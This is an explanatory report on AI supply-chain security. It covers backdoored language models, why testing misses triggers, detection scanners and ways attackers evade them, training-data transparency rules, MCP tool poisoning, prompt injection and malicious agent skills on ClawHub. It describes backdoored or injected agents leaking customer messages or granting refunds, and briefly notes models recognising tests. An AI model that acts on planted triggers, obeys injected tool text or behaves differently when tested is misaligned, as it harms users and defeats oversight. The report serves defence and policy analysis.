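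### Why testing misses triggers

Suppose that a fraction *q* of test inputs contains the trigger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is:

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

For a small *q*, a tester needs about 3/*q* tests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
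| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 3 million |

A test that includes the trigger may still not reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor does not always fire. If it fires with probability *a*, the chance that a test reveals it is *qa* rather than *q*. The rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest model worked on 1.8% of attempts. Even if one test in 1,000 contained that string, 10,000 tests would have about an 84% chance of never producing the command.

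A trigger that is an arbitrary sequence of tokens is far harder to find. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible sequences of ten tokens, so a random try has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of hitting the right one. A computer that had tried a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have had only about a 4 in 10²⁴ chance of finding it.

That calculation assumes that only the exact sequence works, but Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough. One of their triggers was five tokens long, and in a very small Gemma model just one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token were always enough, 100,000 random tries would have a 63% chance of finding it. But other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker can add training examples that teach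 the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

Testers write realistic inputs rather than guessing at random, so their tests may well contain an ordinary trigger such as a brand name. The software firm could run one test for every brand the shop sells, provided it had thought of brands as possible triggers. A date is harder to cover by accident. Tests run in 2025 with the real date would never have contained *SilentCall*'s trigger, so *q* would have been zero and no number of tests would have helped.

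Models can recognise tests too. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported increased signs of this.

Capability tests can miss poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Functional tests of industrial devices have the same weakness.

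### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect.

The first applies to any model, but only if the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the details of the input. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a working trigger. A tester who could inspect the model's internals might notice the added check.

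In the second result, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The result applies to a simpler family of models, which transform each input using random numbers and then learn from the output. The trainer secretly chooses those numbers in a special way, and no efficient method can distinguish them from truly random ones.

Both proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The second proof does not extend to today's large language models, but it still rules out a general guarantee that enough inspection will always find a backdoor.

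An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko considers a trigger rule that reaches the model only through training labels, with the attacker choosing which inputs get the bad answer. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of it. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples could not have entered the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

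The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the software firm would probably get only after customers had claimed many kettle refunds. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key or change the weights directly. For a buyer, this means a dishonest model developer can in principle hide a backdoor better than a dishonest data company that only alters labels.

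### Finding and removing backdoors

Most attackers will not use cryptography to hide a backdoor, and detection methods have improved. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's weights but requires no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model the opening of a conversation with no message in it and records the output under 510 settings. Poisoned models often reproduce some of their training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and adds each one to ordinary questions. A real trigger changes the output a lot and makes it more predictable. It also alters the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

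The scanner caught 36 of the 41 test models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test, and it would raise too many false alarms to be useful on a registry with more than three million models. The researchers had made most of the backdoors themselves, by fine-tuning models with fixed triggers. To find the kettle backdoor, someone would have to add a way of scoring unwanted refunds.

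Other methods look for traces of the trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

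*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that goes further, recovering part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. But an attacker who knows about the method can avoid training the weights it scans and disguise them with noise. These steps reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models disguised with noise.

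Filtering the data takes less effort than examining the finished model. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text of a page, which would make their attack harder but do little about poison that looks like a normal technical document. A filter has to catch nearly all of that poison without discarding too much good text. The poison in *Phantom Transfer* is even harder to filter out. Draganov and colleagues report that knowing exactly how the attacker placed it was not enough to remove it.

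Further training on clean data sometimes helps, as it did against the language-switching backdoor and the preference for Boeing, but it barely affected Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult inputs made them harder to detect. A firm that retrains a suspect model therefore has to test it again, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown.

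Hu and colleagues conclude that the more practical defence is to check what an agent is about to do, whatever caused it. For the shop, requiring an employee to approve large refunds would limit the damage from the kettle backdoor even if nobody discovered the backdoor.

### How often this happens

All the attacks in this section are experiments. The researchers behind the expired-domain attack checked whether anyone was using it at the time and found that nobody was. The two backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face were also research models, and their publishers had declared the backdoors.

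The lack of confirmed cases could mean that real attacks are rare. Criminals who want passwords can put malware in a package such as LiteLLM and get results within hours, while someone who poisons web pages may wait a year or more for a model to train on them, without knowing whether it will work. But victims of a good backdoor have little reason to look for it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it would be for malware. It is a reason to fix default passwords and unpinned packages first, but not a good reason to let an unexamined model issue refunds without a limit.

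### Reading a controller and reading a model

An engineer who suspects a controller can extract its program and read it, though this may take weeks of specialist work. A compromised controller might return a false copy, in which case someone has to read the memory chip directly. But if the program contains a rule such as "open the valve in 2026", some instruction must compare the date with a stored value. That instruction is present before 2026, so a careful reader can find it before the valve opens.

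A model with a hidden rule does not store it as a separate instruction that an expert could read. The condition that triggers the rule is spread across weights that also help the model write French or answer questions about deliveries. Methods like the Microsoft scanner can sometimes recover the condition, but a clean result is not equivalent to a full expert review that found nothing wrong.

Repair is also harder. A plant can reinstall the program that the controller's maker intended to ship. If the software firm discovers the kettle backdoor, it can do something similar by returning to the original base model and fine-tuning it on better data. But if the poison was in the base model's training data, the developer may never have had a clean version to restore.

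## Undisclosed training data

When a base model misbehaves because of something in its training data, usually only the developer can look for the cause. Most developers describe the data in a few general sentences and publish none of it. A company that builds on the model has to take the developer's word about possible poisoning, personal data, copyright and the other models used to make the base model.

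### What suppliers leave out

Developers collect web pages with their own crawlers, download ready-made archives, license newspapers or photo libraries, keep some of their users' conversations and pay people to write examples. They also train on text generated by other models. They then filter the collection, which also changes what the model learns.

| What the supplier does not disclose | What the integrator cannot find out |
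| --- | --- |
| Websites and datasets | Whether strangers could have edited the pages, or whether a dataset later turned out to contain illegal material |
| Filters | Whether they would have removed planted comments or people's home addresses |
| Licensed data | Whether the rightsholders agreed, and to what |
| User data | Whether someone's private conversation could reappear in an answer |
| Text written by other models | Which models this one may have picked up traits from |
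| Instructions to paid writers and raters | Which behaviour the developer asked them to reward |

The last row matters even when nobody is attacking. If a developer told its raters to prefer whatever answer calmed an angry customer, the shop's assistant might grant refunds too readily, and the software firm would not know why.

The firm has a similar problem with the support conversations it bought. It can read them all, but it can't tell from the text whether a person or a model wrote them. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the difference could matter.

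### Withheld, unknown or impossible to check

A supplier may know the answer to one of these questions and refuse to give it. A developer with a licensing contract, for example, knows whose archive it licensed. A law or a large enough customer might force it to answer.

Other suppliers don't know what their training data contains. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data vendor can change how it cleans its data without announcing it, and that the change passes unnoticed into the next dataset unless the developer recorded the state of the source at the time. If the developer made no such record, nobody can recover it later. EU rules allow developers of older models to leave gaps in their disclosures if they explain why the information is missing.

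The third possibility is that the developer gives a full answer, but nobody outside can check it. A developer could also publish an honest-looking list that omits one dataset. Outsiders couldn't confirm the omission by retraining the model on the declared data and comparing the weights, because training doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice, even on the same data. Few could afford to retrain a large model anyway.

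### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a base model), which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern training data. One is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, another is whether it discloses the instructions given to people who write examples, and a third is whether an outsider could recreate the dataset from the description.

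Seven companies completed their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could reply to their draft scores, and the replies raised the average score by nearly ten points, so a low score may partly reflect that a company didn't reply. The Index also gives credit for disclosing information without confirming that it is true.

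The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Companies did worst on the "upstream" indicators, which cover data, computing power and other ingredients. They averaged 9.2 out of 34 on these, or 27%, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for how people use it. IBM scored all 34 upstream points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three at most, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero.

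The later score of 41 is not directly comparable with the earlier 58 because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, leaving only nine unchanged. For example, companies used to get a point for a vague description of what a model could do.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) tests the trend better because it applies the same 24 indicators to successive releases in ten model families. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta listed the sources of the first Llama model's training data and the share taken from each, but its reports on later Llama models have no equivalent list. The method is somewhat biased towards finding losses, since a later release got no credit for an earlier report unless the developer stated that it still applied. But without such a statement, an integrator reading the newer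 report wouldn't know whether the earlier information still applied either.

### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form that developers have to use. How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from:

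- For public datasets, they name each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- For websites they crawled themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.
- For licensed data, they answer only whether they have such licences and for what types of content.
- For other private datasets, they give names only if the names are already public.
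- For text written by other models, they name any general-purpose models on the market that they used, and describe the rest.

The form does not ask for the exact mix of training data, and it asks for sizes only in very broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes such bands as too ambiguous.

The Commission wrote the form mainly to help people exercise legal rights, above all copyright. Its size threshold for naming datasets can therefore easily exclude the sources most worth poisoning, even if it covers those most worth suing over. For example, a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets would not have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens, which is exactly 3% of the total. The 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens, some 700,000 times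 fewer.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

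In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published the required summary of their training data, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Many summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, counted 39 in early August. None of the companies had named the websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated editions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages that edition contained.

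By early December the count had risen to 80, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL also had a preliminary list of another 46 models that it believed needed a summary but had none. It grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness under its own scheme. Small developers and public projects, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

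On 24 August, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In December the Office was still investigating whether the training summaries met the law. It can demand corrections, but it does not check whether a developer used any particular work.

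### GPT-6 Astra's summary as an integrator would read it

Suppose the software firm were considering GPT-6 Astra for the shop's assistant. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the Commission's form. OpenAI describes private datasets from other companies only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The firm would learn that such datasets exist, but not who made them, what they contain or whether anyone examined them.

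| The firm's question | What OpenAI discloses | Is it enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could strangers have written some of the training text? | It used Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot | Yes: they could |
| Which websites did it crawl? | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, without any names | No |
| Did rightsholders license their work? | It ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", and described broad partnerships | No |
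| Could the data include personal details? | It used ChatGPT and Codex conversations, subject to users' settings, and filtered to reduce personal information | Partly: some probably remains |
| Which models wrote training text? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models | Partly |
| What did it tell the people who wrote examples? | Professionals wrote examples of office work | No, though the form does not ask |

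The answer about websites looks like a breach of the rules. The Commission asks for the domain names on the form itself and tells rightsholders in its FAQ to expect them. A company could still argue otherwise, because the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

OpenAI gives the period of its crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. The entry may include pages that someone else had collected earlier, but an integrator has no way to find out.

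Anthropic's answers for Claude Opus 5 are better in some places and worse in others. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a plain "yes" on licensed data and mentions that some of the text came from physical books or papers the company had acquired. But it lists only the types of models that wrote training text, such as large language models, while OpenAI names three models. It describes the crawled sites as including addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

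### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, covering at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. In principle, the question about owners goes further than the EU form, which lets companies withhold the names of private datasets, but a "high-level" answer could still be very vague.

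Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, whose protections include free speech, property and due process.

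On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed. California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, by requiring facts that help people choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that without the law a few companies control what the public can know about these systems. In July, CAIDP, which campaigns for AI regulation, expected the appeals court to decide before the end of the year and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

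### Suppliers' reasons for silence

xAI's argument about trade secrets is not an empty one. A developer may spend a great deal on experiments to find out which sources improve a model and in what proportions, and a competitor who could read the answer would save that money. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted work of other people. That objection works for the material but not for the recipe. A list of websites gives away much less than the proportions do, and neither the EU nor California requires the exact recipe.

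A contract may also prevent disclosure, for example because a publisher doesn't want its other customers to know what it accepted for its archive. Wan and colleagues usually gave a company the point if it explained this, which seems fair because an integrator then at least knows that something has been withheld.

Developers also have good reason to fear lawsuits, since naming a source can give evidence to someone who wants to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. This fear explains the nondisclosure, but it is a poor reason for integrators to accept it, because the sources developers least want to name are the ones most likely to cause trouble later.

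The last reason is that disclosure can help attackers. The expired-domain attack worked because LAION had published its list of image addresses, and researchers could estimate how many planted comments would pass the filters because one set of filters was public. Exact filter settings are therefore worth keeping secret, but there is no point in hiding the use of Common Crawl, since any attacker would guess it.

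IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high on the upstream indicators as the rest, so IBM may disclose more because its customers ask for it. It may also have less to lose by disclosing than a company competing to build the most capable model.

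### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Outsiders can find problems in public training data, but they can do little about them, as happened with LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. After the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, LAION took the dataset offline and later released a cleaned version.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version, and nobody could list all of those models. They included models that people had adapted from Stable Diffusion without using LAION-5B themselves.

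No record lists the models that used a given dataset. The dataset's publisher can't keep one, because anyone can download a public file anonymously. Only model developers could supply the information. If they all declared each model's datasets and parent model in machine-readable form, a search for "LAION-5B" would return every model that used it, directly or through a parent model. If one model in a chain were undeclared, the search would miss all the models derived from it.

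For a private dataset, the investigation would not have got even this far. Nobody outside the developer could have found the images.

### Models released with their training data

A few developers publish nearly everything. Islam and Zaman's sample of 41 releases includes 14 whose developers also released the training code and either the data or enough information to recreate it. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is among them. These 14 met 16 of the 24 indicators on average, while the other 27, released with little more than their weights, met five. Part of this gap results from the grouping method, because access to data and code affected both a model's score and its group.

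Outside researchers have learned a good deal from open datasets. Islam and Zaman cite a 2021 audit of C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl, that found text from unexpected sources and questions from the tests developers use to measure models. The audit also found that C4's filters had removed text associated with minority groups more often than other text. An audit of multilingual web datasets found some text labeled with the wrong language. Other researchers used open data to show that removing duplicates makes a model less likely to repeat its training text word for word.

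None of these discoveries involved a deliberate attack. Open data helps if an integrator already suspects something. The software firm could search the data for the brand of kettle and read what the model had learned about it, and Ai2 runs a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Without a suspicion, the firm would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, and the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed that poisoned examples can look entirely normal.

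Publishing the data also doesn't prove that the model was trained on it and nothing else. But a developer that misreported its training data would leave evidence in public for years, and anyone could compare the published data with the model's behaviour.

### Working backwards from a finished model

If a developer won't publish the data, an outsider can try to infer some of it from the model. The usual starting point is how well the model predicts a given text. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average surprise, or loss, is:

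$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on that text, so a suspiciously low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But it is hard to tell how low a loss must be to count as suspicious. A model predicts a standard legal disclaimer easily whether or not it was trained on that particular copy, and training on a text once, among trillions of other tokens, may barely change the loss.

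Testing many texts together works better. Suppose that training lowers the loss of an average document by only 0.05 standard deviations, measured against the ordinary variation between documents. A tester compares *N* suspect documents with *N* similar ones that the model can't have seen. The expected difference, in standard errors, is:

$$z = 0.05\sqrt{N/2}$$

With 100 documents in each group, *z* is about 0.35, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000, it is about 3.5, which would very rarely occur by chance. The test could therefore be useful to a newspaper with a large archive, but not to a person asking about one letter. The newspaper would still need a fair comparison group. If it uses articles published after the model's training ended, the model may predict them less accurately simply because they describe newer events.

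A data owner can avoid this problem by generating 1,000 random strings, inserting one of them at random into the dataset before selling it, and keeping the other 999 secret. The owner can later test whether a model was trained on the inserted string, because a model that wasn't would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that string the lowest loss of the thousand. The test needs access to the model's probabilities, and the developer's filters might remove a string that looks like gibberish.

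Models sometimes repeat their training text. By 2021, researchers had recovered passages containing personal information from a model's output, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on the same tendency when it looks for triggers. Recovering a long passage word for word is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but failing to recover a passage is very weak evidence that it wasn't. A developer that carefully removes duplicates from its training data also leaves fewer passages to recover.

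No method could recover the whole dataset from a model's weights, because they are too small to contain it. Ten trillion tokens of English take up roughly 40 terabytes. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 2,500 times less. Compression could not shrink the text nearly that much.

These tests are most useful to someone with a particular text to check, such as a publisher with a complaint. They are less useful to the software firm, because it is worried about text it has never seen.

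### Closed firmware and closed data

Makers of industrial controllers are often just as secretive. But Wetzels and colleagues worked out the manufacturers' unpublished protocols without their cooperation, because everything that determined how a device responded to a command was inside the device.

The same approach works only partly for a model. A researcher who downloads the weights has everything that determines the model's answers and can test it without limit, but the training data stays on the developer's computers. Firmware makers also keep their source code, though someone who takes firmware apart can usually write a program that does the same thing as the missing source. Nobody can reconstruct the training data this way, because many different datasets could have led to much the same weights.

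Someone who buys a used controller may find its maker's mistakes and publish them, so outsiders can help hold the maker to account. When an AI developer doesn't disclose its training data, that role falls mainly to people who leak information, courts and regulators.

### Checking data without publishing it

Developers can give customers some assurance about training data without publishing it. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search training data on computers that OpenAI provided. A developer could let an independent auditor do the same for its customers. The auditor could look for known illegal images, pages from expired domains and text generated by undeclared models, and publish only the results. One such audit could serve thousands of integrators, few of which could afford their own.

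A published index would let outsiders do some of the searching without the developer having to release the training data. Islam and Zaman mention Data Portraits, a 2023 method for testing whether a passage is in a collection. An attacker could also use the index to check whether their poisoned text was included.

Cryptography can tie such answers to one fixed dataset. Before training, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes. To prove later that a document was in the dataset, it reveals the document and one hash for each round of pairing. For 10 billion documents that means 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte, and the other documents stay secret. If the developer sorts the hashes before pairing them, it can also prove that a document was absent, but only in that exact form, because changing even one comma gives a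 different hash.

The published number doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset alone. To test this, an auditor could ask for copies of the weights saved during training, rerun some of the stretches between them with the declared data, and check whether the results roughly agree. If training has 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 20 at random, the auditor would detect an undeclared dataset used in 100 of the stretches about 88% of the time, assuming its effect was large enough to notice. A few hundred poisoned documents would probably go undetected, because reruns never match perfectly and the auditor has to tolerate small differences.

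An audit also has to cover private datasets and examples written by contractors, not just web pages. Leaving them out would repeat a mistake made by certifiers of industrial products, who sometimes excluded the part most worth attacking, such as another company's networking library. The developer would have the most say in what the audit covered, because it pays for the audit and knows where all the data is.

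## Plugins and agent skills, and how to limit what they can do

Auditing all the training data would not let the software firm check the text that reaches the model while the assistant is running. Some of that text comes from plugins. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools. Its input includes descriptions and results from every connected plugin, and both can change what it does next.

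### How an agent uses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. In MCP, the plugin's side of the connection is the "server", even if it runs on the same computer, and the assistant's side is the "client". If the shop's order plugin used MCP, a question about a washing machine would go through these steps:

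1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs it needs.
3. The client puts the descriptions into the model's input, together with the firm's instructions and the customer's message.
4. The model produces a request to use the order search, with the order number filled in.
5. The client sends the request to the server, which runs the search.
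6. The result goes into the model's input, and the model writes an answer or asks for another tool.

Text from the plugin's maker enters the model's input at step 3. At step 6, the text that enters may come from anyone who can write to the shop's order system, such as a customer who left a note for the driver.

The action at step 5 runs with whatever access the plugin has. On a personal computer, this is often everything the user can open. In the shop, the plugin's access depends on the keys the software firm gave it, which may open every customer's orders. If they do, a customer who persuades the assistant to look up a neighbour's address is using the shop's permissions, since she has no permission to see it herself.

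The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and see its inputs before they are sent, but each client's developer decides whether to follow these recommendations. The specification also allows a server to change its list of tools, so a plugin maker could replace a harmless tool description with a harmful one after the firm has approved the plugin.

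### Instructions hidden in tool text

Yang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that the model treats a tool's description as trusted context. An attacker can therefore add instructions to the description, a technique researchers call tool poisoning. For example, the order plugin's description could tell the model to include the customer's last few messages with every search. The customer would still see a normal answer while the plugin's maker collected her messages.

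*MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP and defences against them, describes several variations. In tool shadowing, a malicious tool copies the name and description of a trusted one. In a preference manipulation attack, a tool is described as the most accurate or as suitable for all tasks, so that the model chooses it over safer ones. The specification does not prevent two servers from offering tools with the same name, and it warns clients not to rely on a server's name to tell them apart.

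How often these attacks succeed depends a lot on the client. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven clients with four kinds of tool poisoning. All four worked on Cursor, a programming tool, and none worked on Claude Desktop. This gap suggests that a client's design can prevent at least the simpler attacks. However, four kinds of attack are too few to show that a client is safe, and developers update these programs often.

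Poisoned tool results can be as dangerous as poisoned tool descriptions. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March describes how researchers combined a calendar plugin with a tool that runs code, neither of which was malicious. The researchers put instructions in the description of a calendar event, and the agent followed them when it read the calendar.

The same post uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together allow data theft: reading private data, reading text from strangers, and sending information out. An agent may get each from a different tool, so a reviewer who approves 20 tools one by one has not examined any of the 1,140 possible sets of three. An inspector who checked the Polish sites device by device would have missed the attack route for much the same reason.

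### Where the industrial comparison ends

Many industrial controllers accept commands from any device that can reach them over the network, and agents often trust plugins in a similar way. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, and make no further distinctions.

Industrial controllers can require proof of who sent a message and reject altered messages. This is a fairly good defence against commands from strangers, though many plants don't use it. MCP can also authenticate connections, and its July 2026 version tightened the rules for doing so. But authentication shows only that the order plugin is genuine, and a genuine plugin will still pass on a delivery note in which a customer has written instructions for the model.

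An industrial message also has separate places for the operation and the values. In Modbus, for instance, a numeric code for reading or writing comes before the data. A temperature reading of 80 degrees can't become an order to open a valve unless the software interpreting the message has a bug.

Telephone networks once lacked this separation. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the tones controlling the switches travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so people could control the network by whistling. The phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, known as SQL injection, which let text typed into a form become part of a command. Programmers can now send the command and the text to the database separately.

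Language models have no equivalent separation. The firm's instructions, the tool descriptions and the delivery note all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, warns that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent them.

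Developers can mark text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions in it. In the magazine's words, the agency's author considers such measures doomed to failure. That seems right if the aim is to guarantee that attacks fail, but too harsh if the aim is to make them fail more often. A shop would still be better off with a model that ignores 99% of malicious notes, as long as the ones it follows can't do much harm.

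Authentication alone isn't enough in industrial control systems either. The attackers in Poland logged in with valid accounts, so a controller that checked the sender would still have accepted their commands.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is a packaged set of instructions for an agent, usually centred on a text file called SKILL.md. It may contain no program. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became widely popular early in 2026, gets its skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

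*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports the first full audit of the ClawHub registry. It found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. A typical malicious skill had professional-looking documentation that listed "prerequisites", one of which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows the malware came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not open.

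*Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives a larger count from another team, Antiy CERT, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them. In April, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) flagged 2,473 suspicious skills with an automated analysis, then confirmed 627 as malicious by running them and reviewing the evidence by hand.

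| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| 20 April | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The falling share does not prove that ClawHub became safer, because the two teams used different methods. The registry also grew quickly, which would have lowered the share even if ClawHub had removed no malicious skills. ClawHub did remove many of them, and by 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in its records, 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious.

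Most of these attacks applied old techniques to skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 relied on a fake prerequisite. This technique is more effective with an agent, because the agent may install the prerequisite itself. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

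User feedback on ClawHub offers little help in spotting bad skills. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 78% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had no stars or comments. The registry's three automatic scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

To test the scanners, two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught about 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, and the worst about 22%. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, including privacy problems, so the skills the scanners missed were not necessarily malware. The percentages apply only to a pool of 276 skills for which Xiong and Zhang had an exact copy of the version scanned. Still, a user who installed whatever the scanners passed would be taking a considerable risk.

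### Skills that became malicious after people installed them

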